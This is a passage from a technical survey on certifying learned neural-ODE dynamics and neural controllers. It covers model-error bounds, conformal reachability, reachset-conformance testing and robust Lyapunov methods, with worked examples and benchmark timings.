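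With networks of three 64-neuron layers, this method certified all ten test systems in under 95 seconds each. The largest system, a spacecraft model, has five states and two control inputs. dReal, the SMT solver that Abate and colleagues used, exceeded a one-hour limit on eight of the ten. On the water tank, dReal took 459 seconds and this method took 0.56. Larger networks can also follow the true equations more closely. For the jet engine, ε fell from 0.039 with the small network to 0.012 with the large one.

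Even an ε of 0.012 can be too large without a good bound on the separation rate. On the region Mathiesen and colleagues used, the jet engine's Lipschitz constant in the infinity norm is 5.5. Over 1.5 units of time, the formula above gives an error bound of 8.3, though the region is only 2 wide. Replacing the Lipschitz constant with the logarithmic norm, which is at most 2.5, lowers the bound to 0.2.

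The reference for ε can be another neural network instead of a set of equations. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4.2 million parameters on trajectories of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and then trained one with 67,000 parameters to imitate it. They proved in 89 hours that the two differ by at most 0.6. A proof about the small network can therefore carry over to the large one, but not to the Lorenz system, because there is no proven bound on the large network's own error.

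### One controller and three plants

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified a neural network controller on learned models without bounding ε. The controller keeps a car at a safe distance behind another car. They modeled the pair of cars with the original equations from a standard benchmark and, separately, with two neural ODEs trained on simulation data. Both neural ODEs use the known relations between position, speed and acceleration, and learn only how quickly the two cars' accelerations change, given their current and commanded values.

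| Plant | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 14.9 s | safe |
| Linear neural ODE | 0.86 s | safe |
| Neural ODE with tanh neurons | 998.7 s | safe |

All three runs used the same controller and initial conditions. The reachable sets were largely similar, though the original plant's was the smallest and the linear model's was the largest.

Each proof covers only its own plant. The 14.9-second run proves that the original is safe. If Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had analysed only the two learned plants, they would not have proved this. The linear model's larger reachable sets would not have changed that, because a larger set can still miss states that the original reaches.

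The agreement suggests that the safety property has some margin, since it still held when either of two imperfect models replaced the plant. It also shows that NNVODE can analyse a learned plant in a loop with a controller. Verification took 67 times as long with the tanh model, whose neurons are nonlinear, as with the equations it replaced.

Because the original equations are known, a tool like that of Mathiesen and colleagues could bound the difference between the learned and original accelerations over the region that the tube covers. NNVODE could then complete the argument by repeating the analysis with that disturbance. The result would still concern a benchmark and not a road vehicle. Air resistance, for instance, grows with speed, but the learned part of these models does not receive speed as an input, so w would have to account for all of that effect.

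### When there are only measurements

If the real system's equations are unknown, no program can check every state, and ε depends on an assumption that the data cannot fully confirm. Feedback makes ε harder to justify because a controller chooses its actions from the current state and so affects which states the system visits. Data recorded under one controller may provide little information about the states reached under another.

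A Lipschitz assumption extends each measurement to its surroundings. Suppose the real vector field has Lipschitz constant K and the model has constant L. If the model's error at a measured state is m, then within a distance r of that state it is at most

m + (K + L) r.

In the running example, if both constants are 1 and the model is exactly right at every measured state, guaranteeing ε = 0.01 requires every state to lie within 0.005 of a measurement. That takes 46 measurements between 0.14 and 0.6. The same spacing in ten dimensions takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ measurements. Mathiesen and colleagues give a similar construction that turns a Lipschitz constant into bounds for their verifier, and they describe it as conservative.

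The weak point is K, because no finite number of measurements can give an upper bound on it. Two measurements can give only a lower bound. Contact can violate the assumption altogether, because forces may jump when a gripper touches something. However, the bound does not depend on how often the system visits a state. It still holds after a change of controller if the new trajectories stay in the measured region and the measurements also cover the new control inputs.

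Conformal prediction replaces the smoothness assumption with one about how the data arise. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a controller together with a network that predicts the next state. They then calibrate the network on 1,000 trajectories to get, for each step t, a radius around the predicted state that should contain the real one. The radius comes from errors measured after t steps, so they don't need to calculate how a one-step error grows.

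Next, they take 2,000 new starting states and count those for which every ball avoids the unsafe states. If this happens for a share v of N starting states, their theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that a run is safe:

(v − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) (1 − α)(1 − δ).

α is the fraction of trajectories allowed to escape the balls, and δ allows for an unrepresentative sample of starting states. With the paper's settings, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound cannot exceed 0.83, even if all 2,000 starting states pass. A smaller α would raise this maximum but would require larger balls.

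The theorem also assumes that escapes are rare from each starting state, but conformal prediction limits their rate only on average. Using v − α in place of v(1 − α) would avoid this assumption and change little when nearly all starting states pass.

On a cart-pole task, the method guaranteed safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, while none of the five other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20. Two of them matched it on drone tasks, but mostly because their drones had learned to stay in place.

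Like other conformal bounds, this one holds only if new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A heavier load can change that distribution, and so can a new controller. Ma and colleagues therefore collect fresh trajectories with the current controller in every round of training, and their final certificate holds for only one controller.

A single error bound for the whole state space is also looser than necessary where the model is accurate. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) bounds neural perception errors with conformal bounds that vary with the state, and passes them to a reachability tool. The same idea would suit a learned vector field.

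### Conformance testing

Conformance testing widens the set of behaviors a model allows until it includes every recorded run. Lützow and colleagues keep the model's original equations but add uncertainty to them, the starting state and the inputs. A linear program then finds the smallest uncertainty that explains the data. In the running example, suppose a real run from 0.4 ends at 0.140 after one unit of time. The model ends at 0.151, and the smallest ε that lets the disturbed model reach 0.140 is about 0.016.

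Reachset conformance requires each measurement of the real system to lie in the model's reachable set at that time. This is enough to transfer to the real system a claim that some state is unreachable. Trace conformance is stricter and requires a single run of the model to reproduce the whole recording.

Lützow and colleagues illustrate the difference between reachset and trace conformance with a pendulum at rest that is pushed once, to an angle of either a or −a, and is still there at the next measurement. The reachable set at both times is {a, −a}. A real pendulum that moved from a to −a would pass the reachset test, though no single run of the model does this. A claim such as "an angle that starts positive stays positive" therefore requires trace conformance, in which each measured trajectory must match a single run of the model. Simulation conformance also requires the internal states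 to match, so they must be measured.

The method applies to discrete-time models with twice-differentiable equations. A tanh neural ODE with a fixed-step solver would qualify, but a ReLU one would not.

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes reachset conformance as necessary and sufficient for safety properties to transfer from the model to the real system, but adds that tests can check it only on the recorded runs. The verifier must also use the same reachability algorithm as the conformance test or a looser one, because the test may accept a recorded state only because it lies among the extra points of an over-approximation. A tighter algorithm would exclude that state.

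Lützow and colleagues derive a bound on the probability that the model also explains unrecorded runs. Like a conformal bound, it holds only for runs from the same distribution as the tests. In experiments on simulated systems and an industrial robot, their models covered new behaviour more reliably than the alternatives they tried, with uncertainty sets of similar or smaller size.

*Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) combined this kind of identification with controller design for physical robots. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proves that connecting subsystems in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop preserves conformance. Engineers can therefore test each part separately, but the test inputs still have to resemble those the part will receive once the loop is closed.

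### Controllers that allow for model error

A Lyapunov function can include the disturbance as well. For the running example with V = x²,

V' = 2x(−tanh(x) + w),

which is negative whenever tanh|x| exceeds |w|. With |w| ≤ 0.01, this holds outside [−0.01, 0.01]. The real system therefore settles within about 0.01 of zero, but the proof cannot show that it reaches zero. If the model is more accurate near the resting point, say |w| ≤ 0.5|x|, then V falls everywhere between −1.9 and 1.9 except at zero, and every trajectory from that range converges to zero.

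*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) trains controllers for disturbances of this second kind, whose bound depends on the state. Its verifier splits the state space into boxes and bounds the networks with higher-order Taylor expansions. The tests covered six systems, including a cart-pole, a two-dimensional quadrotor and a robot arm.

Another approach builds the guarantee into the model. *Safe Data-Driven Control and Dynamical Learning via Constrained Neural Architectures* (2026) constrains a neural ODE so that its convergence is guaranteed by a set of matrix inequalities that standard software can solve. For a related type of learned model, it certifies input-to-state stability, meaning a bounded disturbance can cause only a bounded deviation.

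The same approach also covers errors in the controller. Model predictive control chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem, which can be too slow for real-time use. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) replaces the optimisation with a network and treats the network's error as a bounded disturbance on the control input. If the original controller is designed to tolerate that disturbance, its guarantees also hold for any network that meets the error bound.

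*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses an SMT solver to verify a neural controller and its Lyapunov function. The solver works on a model identified from data, so whether the certificate holds for the real system depends on how accurate that model is.

Learned dynamics also have a limited range. *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) acknowledges that its networks train on a bounded region, and that a robot may no longer converge if it starts or drifts outside the region of attraction. *SSP* (2026), which learns a neural ODE for the da Vinci surgical robot, uses a barrier function to keep the robot where the model has training data. The controller then enforces the region condition from the start of this section. But it relies on the learned model to do this, so the barrier needs a margin for w at the edge of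 the region, where data are often thinnest.
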